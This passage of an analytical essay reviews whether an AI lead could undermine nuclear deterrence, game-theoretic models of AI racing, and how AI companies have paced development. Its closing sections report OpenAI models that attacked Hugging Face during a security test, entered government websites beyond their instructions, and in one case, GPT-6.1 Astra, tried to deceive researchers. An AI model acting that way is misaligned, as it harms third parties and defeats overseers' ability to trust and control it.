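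If AI progress becomes fast enough, a short lead could turn into a large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. He expects the military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

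*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for OpenAI, gives an example of how faster research could become a military threat. If AI had made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, the field would have made a century of further progress by 2040. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but submarine detection would already have reached the level otherwise expected fifty years after that submarine's retirement.

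But faster thinking doesn't by itself speed up physical tests, such as trying out a submarine sensor at sea. If tests take half of a research project's time, even an infinitely fast AI can only halve the total. For a tenfold gain, the tests must take no more than a tenth of the original time, or they must be sped up too.

To disarm a nuclear power, a state has to take away its secure second strike. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to do this. The attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could shoot down the missiles the rival fires back.

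Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes an unusually concrete case that AI could open up these routes without superintelligence, perhaps by the mid-2030s. He thinks deterrence has lasted so far because defeating it costs too much, not because physics rules it out. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. But if AI does the engineering and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, while a rival with weaker AI still pays $1 million for a missile, that ratio is reversed. The leading state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It could also afford radar satellites to search the oceans for submarine wakes and the roads for missile trucks, and underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites found.

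In the longer *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that such an attack would be most feasible without warning during peacetime. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrison, their bombers at known airfields, and most of their submarines in port, so only a handful of submarines at sea have unknown positions. Missiles fired from close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while a government would need fifteen or more to assess the warning and order a response. This is a serious reply to the objection that an attacker would have to search a continent and an ocean. But the defender could remove much of the attacker's advantage by sending out more trucks and submarines whenever it feared an attack.

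Pimpale's cost estimate also looks optimistic. He relies on the accounts of two launch companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to spend the 31 to 51 per cent that goes on making and launching rockets, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, making and launching rockets would also have to become two thirds to four fifths cheaper. Some of the remaining costs might fall, since a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand.

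### How large the lead is, and how long it takes to use

Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. He gives no source for the figure and thinks the lead could easily reverse. The writer Charles Ferguson thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's (*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, 2026).

Even Pimpale's figure of a seven-month lead is much shorter than the two to five years he estimates a state would need to turn a sufficient AI lead into a working ability to disarm its rival. A rival that stayed seven months behind would have AI as good as the leader started with well before the leader finished building, so the leader's advantage would have to grow in the meantime. Pimpale thinks it could, because better AI speeds up AI development, and because laboratories that now leak secrets whenever researchers change jobs might stop once governments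 treated those secrets as vital to national security.

A single number may not be able to describe the gap between the leader and its rivals. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) responds to Dario Amodei's warning that a China ahead in AI could militarily dominate democracies, for example with AI-driven drones. It argues that a country can lead in models while trailing in its ability to find the minerals for those drones, build the factories, train the units and move them to the battlefield. Charles Ferguson's figures illustrate the point. He expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while an American plan of December 2025 aimed at 300,000 military drones by 2027. However, China has not fought a war since 1979 and has little combat data for training military AI.

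Armed forces are also slow to absorb new tools. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

### Why a disarming strike would be hard to trust

Fearon, whose models of first-strike advantage and preventive war were discussed earlier, disputes the claim that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm or conquer a well-prepared nuclear power.

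If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he says, there would be no sensible policy to discuss. Even racing would be pointless, because nobody could safely trust their own government with it. He therefore starts by asking what AGI could not do. It could not predict which way an attack will come if a general decides by tossing a coin in private. It also could not predict an outcome that depends on a vast number of small events it has no information about, such as whether two countries will be at war in a given year.

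To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers (some of them in the air) and buried stocks of weapons at nearly the same moment, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned. Suppose there are 300 targets, and each attack has an independent 99 per cent chance of success. The attacker should expect three targets to survive and has only a 5 per cent chance of destroying all 300. If each attack has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying every target is still only 74 per cent. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

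The attacker also would not know those percentages, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole nuclear force. Engineers, by contrast, can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day. AGI might produce better simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether they were better or badly misleading. The failures also might not be independent, because targeting software that misreads one kind of decoy will probably misread every copy of it.

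The defender can make a disarming strike harder at modest cost by building decoys, changing the routes of its missile trucks at random and keeping more bombers in the air. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if AGI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no hostile navy could follow. A state could also hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits.

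Missile defence would have to intercept whatever survived. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each of 11 incoming warheads, and the misses were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance that at least one warhead got through. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could make interceptors cheaper and better at telling warheads from decoys, but it could also help an attacker build decoys and vary its missiles' paths.

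Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. Fearon notes that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and suggests that small nuclear devices could be smuggled the same way. He concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument, but says the world might then have worse problems than nuclear weapons.

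Some of these countermeasures are alarming. A nuclear device hidden in a foreign port, for example, preserves deterrence but also creates a new way for a war to start by accident. Fearon claims only that states could restore their second-strike capability, and he accepts that they might react to AGI with a costly and risky arms race to do so.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect a disarming strike would need to be. Most academic theorists think that destroying nine tenths of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would be no use, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI looks more dangerous on this second view, since it could greatly reduce the expected damage from retaliation without making a strike safe.

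*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile: (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from the attempt itself. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize must be worth 1,020 when the chance of success is 50 per cent, 122 when it is 90 per cent, and about 20 when it is 99 per cent. A leader who wrongly believed that AI had raised the odds from 50 to 99 per cent would therefore find a strike worthwhile for a prize about a fiftieth as large.

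The paper then contrasts this with a race to AGI, in which it assumes that the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate, so no equivalent of *D* deters anyone. Fearon disputes this assumption. If the loser can still retaliate with its submarines, *D* still applies, and winning the race doesn't bring the domination that made it worth fighting over.

### Whether enough data would find everything

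Edward Geist, a scholar at RAND, argues that some of the difficulty of sensor fusion is mathematical, so faster computers would not remove it. Sensor fusion means combining readings from satellites, radar, sonar and spies into one picture of where everything is. Herbert Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) reviews Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023).

One problem is that the readings may be wrong, and the enemy may have planted some of them. Someone must decide which to trust before a computer can combine them. More data doesn't settle that, because the new data may be unreliable too. The other problem is that the number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of contacts. If each contact could be a real missile truck or a decoy, 20 contacts allow about a million combinations and 40 allow about a trillion. Further readings rule some combinations out, but the computer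 has to work out how each reading bears on all the others. Geist argues that this work can grow faster than any increase in computing power, so the answer might come too late for a planned attack.

Lin, who admires the book, notes two limits to this argument. The mathematical result concerns the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. An approximate answer also often takes far less computing than the best one. Both points matter a good deal for an army trying to find most of an enemy's tanks, but less for a disarming strike, because reliably finding even nine tenths of the submarines isn't good enough. The defender will also try to create the worst case. A review in Insight Turkey describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to generate false signals, spoof radar and overload the enemy's analysts.

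Lin thinks the defender has the easier task, because it knows its own forces and can test its countermeasures against them, while the attacker has to guess. He also recalls that in 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. That period has ended, yet according to Charles Ferguson, the United States failed to find and destroy many of Iran's mobile launchers in their 2026 war, though Iran was much weaker. Ferguson blames obsolete equipment and thinks tens of thousands of AI-guided drones a day would have found many more.

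The evidence on submarines is more mixed. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Yet the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, when they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy thinks this tracking never came close to making a splendid first strike possible. Still, the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, and a state that ignored its rival's progress in AI might be too.

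### Why wealth would not allow conquest

A state might instead hope to dominate through economic size. If AGI multiplied American output, for example, the United States might try to outbuild every other country. Before 1945 that would have been a good plan, because a country's safety depended on the size of its army relative to its neighbours', and a large economy could pay for a large army.

Fearon's counterexample is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population, 2 per cent of China's and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it still can't safely invade North Korea or even make it give up its weapons. A state can destroy a city with a nuclear missile without first defeating an army, so extra tanks and factories don't protect its rival.

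Fearon compares a pre-nuclear war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy notes, but that has given Washington little power over Moscow on the matters Russian leaders care about most.

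The argument applies only to states that have nuclear weapons, and only to matters they would risk a nuclear war over. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might take territory from a non-nuclear country, or marginal territory from a nuclear one. He mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. So even if being first could never let the United States or China occupy the other's capital, it could still matter enough to fight over in the Taiwan Strait.

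### The objection that superintelligence is unforeseeable

Rendall and colleagues doubt that listing countermeasures can settle the question. They write that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Gorillas could not have foreseen the rifle, however carefully they thought about the rivals they had already met.

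Fearon replies, in effect, that some limits hold for any intelligence. A superintelligence still can't know the result of a coin toss it has no information about, or test a strike that can happen only once. This seems right, but it shows only that certain methods would fail. It doesn't rule out methods we can't imagine, which are the kind the gorilla failed to consider.

A related objection is that progress has always been slow enough for rivals to adapt, but an intelligence explosion might change that. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could protect its forces, and Moscow would have been tempted to strike first.

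Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly share Fearon's view, but they take this danger seriously. They think it depends on whether the leading state can turn AI progress into weapons faster than its rivals can adapt. If it can, there will be windows of vulnerability. These would be hard to detect if the breakthrough were software that made better use of intelligence the leader already collected. A rival would notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean, but it might never learn that an American program had become much better at analyzing old satellite images.

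A state with such a window may still not attack, however. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. To attack, a president would have to launch hundreds of warheads based on the output of an AI system that had never done the job before. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such a claim without question, even if the system reported complete certainty. Deciding to trust the answer would then be the slow step, and an intelligence explosion does little to speed that up.

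### Offence and defence on the battlefield

A state that can't disarm its rival might still gain by attacking first with conventional weapons, if AI favoured the attacker. Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender. Soldiers have to move in the open to take territory, and AI makes anything moving there easier to see and hit. Machine guns also favoured the defender before 1914, though most general staffs did not believe it.

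The war in Ukraine supports him. Charles Ferguson says the front has become a zone 20 miles wide where people often survive for only minutes. Drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties, and Ukraine hit about 180,000 targets in May 2026, according to its commander-in-chief. Russia can no longer advance, despite its far larger population and economy. Ukrainian officials have a reason to exaggerate some of these figures, but nobody disputes that attacking across open ground now brings very heavy losses.

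Ferguson himself, however, thinks AI strongly favours major powers, and that Ukraine is holding out only because Russia has used its resources so badly. He argues that a modern American force could have covered Iran's coast with drones and destroyed most of its military assets. This conflicts with Fearon's view less than it appears to, because drones may make attacks from a distance harder to resist while also making land harder to occupy. Air bases, ports and large ships can't dig in, and American bases in the western Pacific are already exposed to Chinese missiles. A conventional first strike would gain the most against such targets. Fearon thinks that mobile launchers, submarines and dispersed bombers could survive one if the defender has time to build them.

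Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests why the answer may change over time. It examines what happens when both sides in a conflict invest more, which is roughly what cheap AI-guided weapons allow. In its model of a ground invasion, growth on both sides helps the attacker while the defender has too few forces to cover the whole front, and helps the defender once they can cover all of it. Ukraine's drones seem to have brought the front there to this later stage. A surprise attack might still give the attacker an advantage in a war between forces with few drones.

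### Offence and defence in cyber operations

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of attacks on software. Suppose, for example, that a program has 10 flaws, and that attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If both find a tenth of the flaws, the attacker will have 0.9 usable flaws on average. If both find half, it will have 2.5. But if both find nine tenths, the average falls back to 0.9, and if both find 99 per cent, it falls to 0.1. Improving AI on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

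The result changes when one side is better at finding flaws. If the attacker finds nine of ten flaws and the defender finds only five, an average of 4.5 are open to attack. So in cyber operations, the size of the lead could matter more than the general level of AI.

It isn't clear which stage cyber operations have reached. Pimpale takes Anthropic's Mythos as a sign of what AI can do for attackers. He thinks flaws found by AI could help a state confuse or delay its rival's launch-on-warning system, though probably not hack it outright. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix their own flaws. Fearon presumes that a leap in cyber offence would bring a leap in defence too, and he can't say which would gain if both countries had equally good AI.

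A defender can sometimes prove mathematically that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. Even a superintelligent attacker could not do what a correct proof rules out. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state, and it does not protect against a bribed technician or a faulty chip.

The most important software for a disarming strike is in the networks that control nuclear weapons, which in the United States include more than 150 separate systems. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time. It could not test its software on the real target, because a test might look like the start of a war. Once it cut communications, it would also have to destroy the weapons quickly, because the loss of communications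 alone would only delay retaliation.

Retaliation may not require leaders to give an order after an attack. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Fearon adds that mutual hacking might make war slightly less likely, because a state that can't be sure its own systems are free of intruders can't be confident that a complicated attack will go as planned. This holds only if both sides are about equally good at hacking. A state that could find every intruder in its own networks while blinding its rival's would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least briefly, but Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic.

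### Acting on a mistaken belief

On present evidence, the first state with AGI probably could not disarm a nuclear rival that had taken reasonable precautions, and a seven-month lead looks too short for the attempt. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. Brundage warns that a state which thought its deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first.

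Schelling's model illustrates how strong the effect could be. In the earlier example of two states with a secure second strike, a government would attack only if it thought the chance of being attacked was at least five in six. Suppose it wrongly comes to believe that its rival's AI has located its submarines, so that it expects to lose 100 instead of 70 if it waits and the rival strikes. Its threshold falls to five in nine, although neither side's weapons have changed.

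Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, even from a leader who believes it would work, because few political aims would seem worth the risk. He worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. The belief could do harm well before a crisis. Pimpale expects worried governments to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions, rely more on launching at the first warning and target the AI industries behind their rivals' power. Rivals would have trouble telling several of these steps from preparations to attack.

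It would also be hard to talk a government out of the belief. States can't count AI as they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues note that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. The leading state can't easily prove that it hasn't learned to find submarines, and it may not want to, since the suspicion gives it some leverage. Evidence about today's sensors also won't reassure an official who fears a capability nobody has yet imagined.

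## Deploying AI early for fear that a rival will do so first

A government or company that fears coming second in AI can deploy its own system sooner, with less testing than it would otherwise want, without attacking anyone. This resembles the rush to mobilize in 1914, because each side hurries when it expects the other to. But haste alone is not crisis instability, which arises only when states fear being struck first.

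If two laboratories each cut their safety tests from three months to three weeks because they fear losing customers to each other, a faulty system is more likely to reach the public, but the two could go on like this for years without a crisis. The danger is more immediate if a state is about to switch on a system that can find all of its rival's missile submarines. For the rival, this is much like watching an enemy complete its mobilization. It has to act before the system goes into use, and if it has nothing comparable to deploy, that may mean using force.

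The laboratories risk an accident, while the two states risk a war. Formal models of AI races mostly describe the kind of careless haste seen in the laboratories, but some get their strongest results by assuming that the loser is as helpless as the state whose submarines have been found.

### Whether to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, presents the simplest of these models. Two countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first and gets a benefit *A*, while the other adopts the technology later and gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which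 stands for dangers such as losing control of the system or its use to make weapons of mass destruction.

A country whose rival keeps to the baseline can gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating, but loses *c* by doing so. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each does better by keeping to the baseline as long as the other does.

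Suppose *A* is 100, *c* is 10, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 30 per cent chance of being first. The table gives a country's average payoff when second place is worth 10 and when it is worth 60.

| | *B* = 10, rival at baseline | *B* = 10, rival accelerates | *B* = 60, rival at baseline | *B* = 60, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country at baseline** | 55 | 27 | 80 | 62 |
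| **Country accelerates** | 63 | 45 | 78 | 70 |

When second place is worth 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 45 each, rather than the 55 they would get if both held back. When second place is worth 60, a country that accelerates alone gets 78, less than the 80 it would get if both held back, so mutual restraint can last. This is because losing the race is less bad, not because the technology is any safer. With these numbers, the change happens when second place is worth half as much as first.

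Whether restraint lasts also depends on how much a country's chance of being first falls if it goes slowly while its rival accelerates. Suppose the chance fell only from 50 to 45 per cent, and accelerating alone raised it by the same 5 points. Even if second place were worth only 10, which is 90 less than first, accelerating alone would gain a country 0.05 × 90 = 4.5. That is less than the 10 it would lose by accelerating, so restraint could last.

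In every version, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country is enough to bring the full cost *c* on both. Abraham and colleagues say they would like to relax this assumption. If a second accelerating country added another 20 to the cost, then with *B* at 10 each country would get 25 when both accelerated, less than the 27 it would get by holding back while its rival accelerated, so only one would accelerate.

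In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in each round until somebody builds AGI, and they earn some return on investment in the meantime. When second place is worth 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 8 if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of that is one in ten, restraint holds as long as careful development yields at least about 0.9 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is one half, it has to yield at least 8 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It is also doubtful that careful development yields more than accelerating for companies that compete to sell the newest model.

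### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, takes the idea of a shared cost much further. The first state to deploy AGI pays *I* to do so. With probability π, the system works as intended and produces a prize *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe and each state loses *D*.

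The leader's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, so the size of *D* does not affect whether a state prefers to lead or follow. The state prefers to lead when the prize, *V*, exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets no prize. A state would then rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than about 11, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 122. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 50, the leader's expected loss is 65 and the follower's is 100. Leading is better by 35, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the expected losses are 965 and 1,000,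 so leading is still better by 35. The suicide region widens, because the prize must now exceed about 1,122 for deployment to have a positive expected value.

Tan attributes the problem to the winner taking everything and proposes that states agree in advance to share the prize. But in his model, sharing has little effect until the shares are nearly equal. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the threshold for deploying only from 11 to 22, and the suicide region disappears only when the follower gets about 48 per cent.

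The result depends at least as much on another assumption, that if a state waits, its rival will deploy at the same level of risk, so waiting brings no safety. If instead the rival will deploy only with probability *r* when the state waits, and the follower gets nothing, the threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*)/π. This is 67 if there is an even chance that the rival deploys, and 22 if the chance is 90 per cent. In the 90 per cent case, it rises to 122 if the catastrophe is ten times worse. The size of the disaster is irrelevant only to a state that is certain its rival will deploy. If there is an even chance that the rival deploys and the follower also gets a quarter of the prize, the threshold is about 107, nearly ten times the original figure.

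In Schelling's model of surprise attack, too, a side can have reason to move because it expects its rival to move. Tan claims that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of *D*. But if the disaster also made each side think the other had become more cautious, *r* would fall and the race might slow considerably.

The model gives a different result when states trust themselves more than their rivals. If a state thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 80 per cent, deploying first reduces the expected damage by a tenth of *D*, or 100. That is ten times the cost of deploying, so the state would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. In this case, a worse possible catastrophe gives the state more reason to deploy first. Both sides may reason this way, though they can't both have the safer system. Tan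 finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman.

### Whether both sides would rather not race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the usual premises for racing, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. They argue that the same premises make racing a bad idea. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. A lead that large would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the state kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it might be able to overthrow their own country's democracy.

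On this view, two governments that understood the danger would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They call this a trust dilemma because each state does best by holding back if the other does too. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than one in nine.

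That low figure depends heavily on giving the state that loses the race a payoff of zero. If losing means being at the mercy of an enemy, the payoff might be −50. A state would then need to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before holding back was the better choice. Katzke and Futerman describe such helplessness as the worst outcome for a state, so their premises seem to support a figure closer to 86 per cent.

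Katzke and Futerman give a similar example in which the United States thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. So it goes ahead, although it knows the project might destroy humanity. It would stop if inspections could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This seems optimistic, since the leading companies train general-purpose models and sell them to the public.

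RAND's condition helps explain why one group finds a prisoner's dilemma and the other a trust dilemma. Which dilemma the race is depends on how the danger of accelerating compares with the gap between first and second place. Katzke and Futerman assume that both are enormous, and their hopeful conclusion depends on assuming that the danger is larger. An official who thought the risk of losing control was negligible could agree with them about military advantage and still want to race.

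### The state that is slightly behind

These models treat the two sides as equals. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask in *Safety Not Guaranteed* how the risk changes when one side is ahead. In their model, both states learn more about a technology over time. Each period, a state chooses to wait, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. The payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing, and −1 for each side in a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between the states, assumed to be less than 1 so that a shared disaster is always worse than losing.

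In a simplified calculation, whether a state that is behind deploys early depends on its chance of winning and on how bad it thinks losing would be. Suppose the harm to it is 0 if it wins, 1 if there is a disaster and *e* if its rival wins. If it waits, it will certainly lose. If it deploys now, it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of losing anyway. Its expected harm is 0.1 + 0.6*e* if it deploys and *e* if it waits, so it will deploy if *e* is above 0.25. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 2 per cent, and the chance of disaster is still 10 per cent, it will deploy only if *e* is above 0.83.

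The most dangerous laggard is therefore hostile to the leader and not far behind. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, where the runner most likely to cut a corner is the one who can win only by cheating. If the laggard catches up, it can often get the same performance at less risk and has a fair chance of winning without a gamble, so a close race between bitter enemies can be safer than one with a clear leader. Between milder rivals, a close race can be more dangerous, because the laggard starts taking risks only once it has caught up.

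They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states avoid the most powerful version of the technology when each use has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. When the chance is below about 17 per cent, the states always use the most powerful version they can. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further improvements would reduce the danger, because the states would already be using the most powerful version they could.

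The leader also has a reason to hurry, because winning early ends the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare these incentives to those for preventive attack. In their model, though, a strong dislike of losing is enough to make the laggard hurry, even if it doesn't fear an attack. The main results also hold when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, so the pressure to cut corners doesn't depend on the harm being shared, as it does in Tan's model.

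*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just done so, and less often when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk explained less of their behaviour. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and a player in a game has far less to lose than a government. Still, they suggest that a government's caution may depend more on where it thinks it stands in the race than on its general attitude to risk.

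### What companies have done

Some AI companies have written the fear of a less careful rival into their policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from its models, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to a danger that another developer had already created, which is very close to the cancellation in Tan's model.

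In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, cites shortened testing as a sign that competition is already eroding caution. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess new models, down from months. Better tools may explain part of that change, so testing time is an imperfect measure of care. Tan adds that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, after its two leaders resigned in May 2024.

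In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI slowed down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons. During a security test in July, OpenAI's models had carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under OpenAI's framework.

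刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the Brakes"), reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold when the rest resumed. OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company was under commercial pressure at the time. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and some of its investors were disappointed.

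A second slowdown followed in September, when OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. A week later, on 28 September, it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had also tried to deceive researchers in tests.

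OpenAI's decision counts against the simplest version of the race story. The company was behind its main rival in revenue but stopped training after a warning, whereas the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model might have been expected to gamble. This is limited evidence, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, so it gave up an upgrade but kept its place in the market. Some readers of the August announcement also suspected that safety was a convenient excuse for a disappointing training run, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

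Tan's model can partly explain this. It predicts that a state or company will be more careful if deploying an unsafe system would bring it a penalty that its rival escapes. In the earlier example, a private penalty of 500 raises the threshold for deploying from 11 to 67. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can lose customers and face lawsuits, while its competitors may gain. Governments are less exposed to such penalties, and a military system's failures might stay secret. OpenAI's restraint is therefore weak evidence of what Washington or Beijing would do with a system it considered vital to its security.

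Amodei's call on 12 September to slow down is better evidence of what companies want than of what they will do alone. He told CBS News that AI's exponential growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) notes that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic days earlier, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government for regulation. An executive in a prisoner's dilemma might call for a slowdown and keep racing, but one in a coordination game would have a real reason to call for it, because each company's willingness to slow down depends on what it expects the others to do. Altman's support, followed by the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, fits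 the coordination game somewhat better.

### When a race becomes a crisis

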